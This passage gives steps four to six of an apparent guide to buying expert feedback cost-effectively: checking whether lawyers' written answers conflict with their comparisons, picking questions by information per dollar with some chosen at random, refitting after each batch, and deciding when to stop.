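4. **Check for a conflict.** If the lawyers' written answers predict their comparisons worse than noise can explain, the company should look for the cause before it buys more. Studies with drivers and risky choices show that such conflicts occur, but not how well this check detects them.

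5. **Buy the item with the most bits per dollar.** The candidates should include different experts as well as different kinds of feedback, and the company should look two or three purchases ahead where it can. Simulations and small user studies support choosing questions by information gain when there are few features. With many features, it would be prudent to choose a share of the questions at random, perhaps a fifth, and compare how well each group improves predictions on answers held back from training.

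6. **Refit after each batch and decide whether to continue.** New answers may show that an expert is tiring or that a coefficient was wrong, which changes both the weights and the next purchase. The company should stop when no item, and no short series of items, would improve its decisions by more than it costs. The evidence for stopping rules comes from simulated users, so a company that is about to stop could first buy ten more comparisons for $200 and see whether they change anything it would do.
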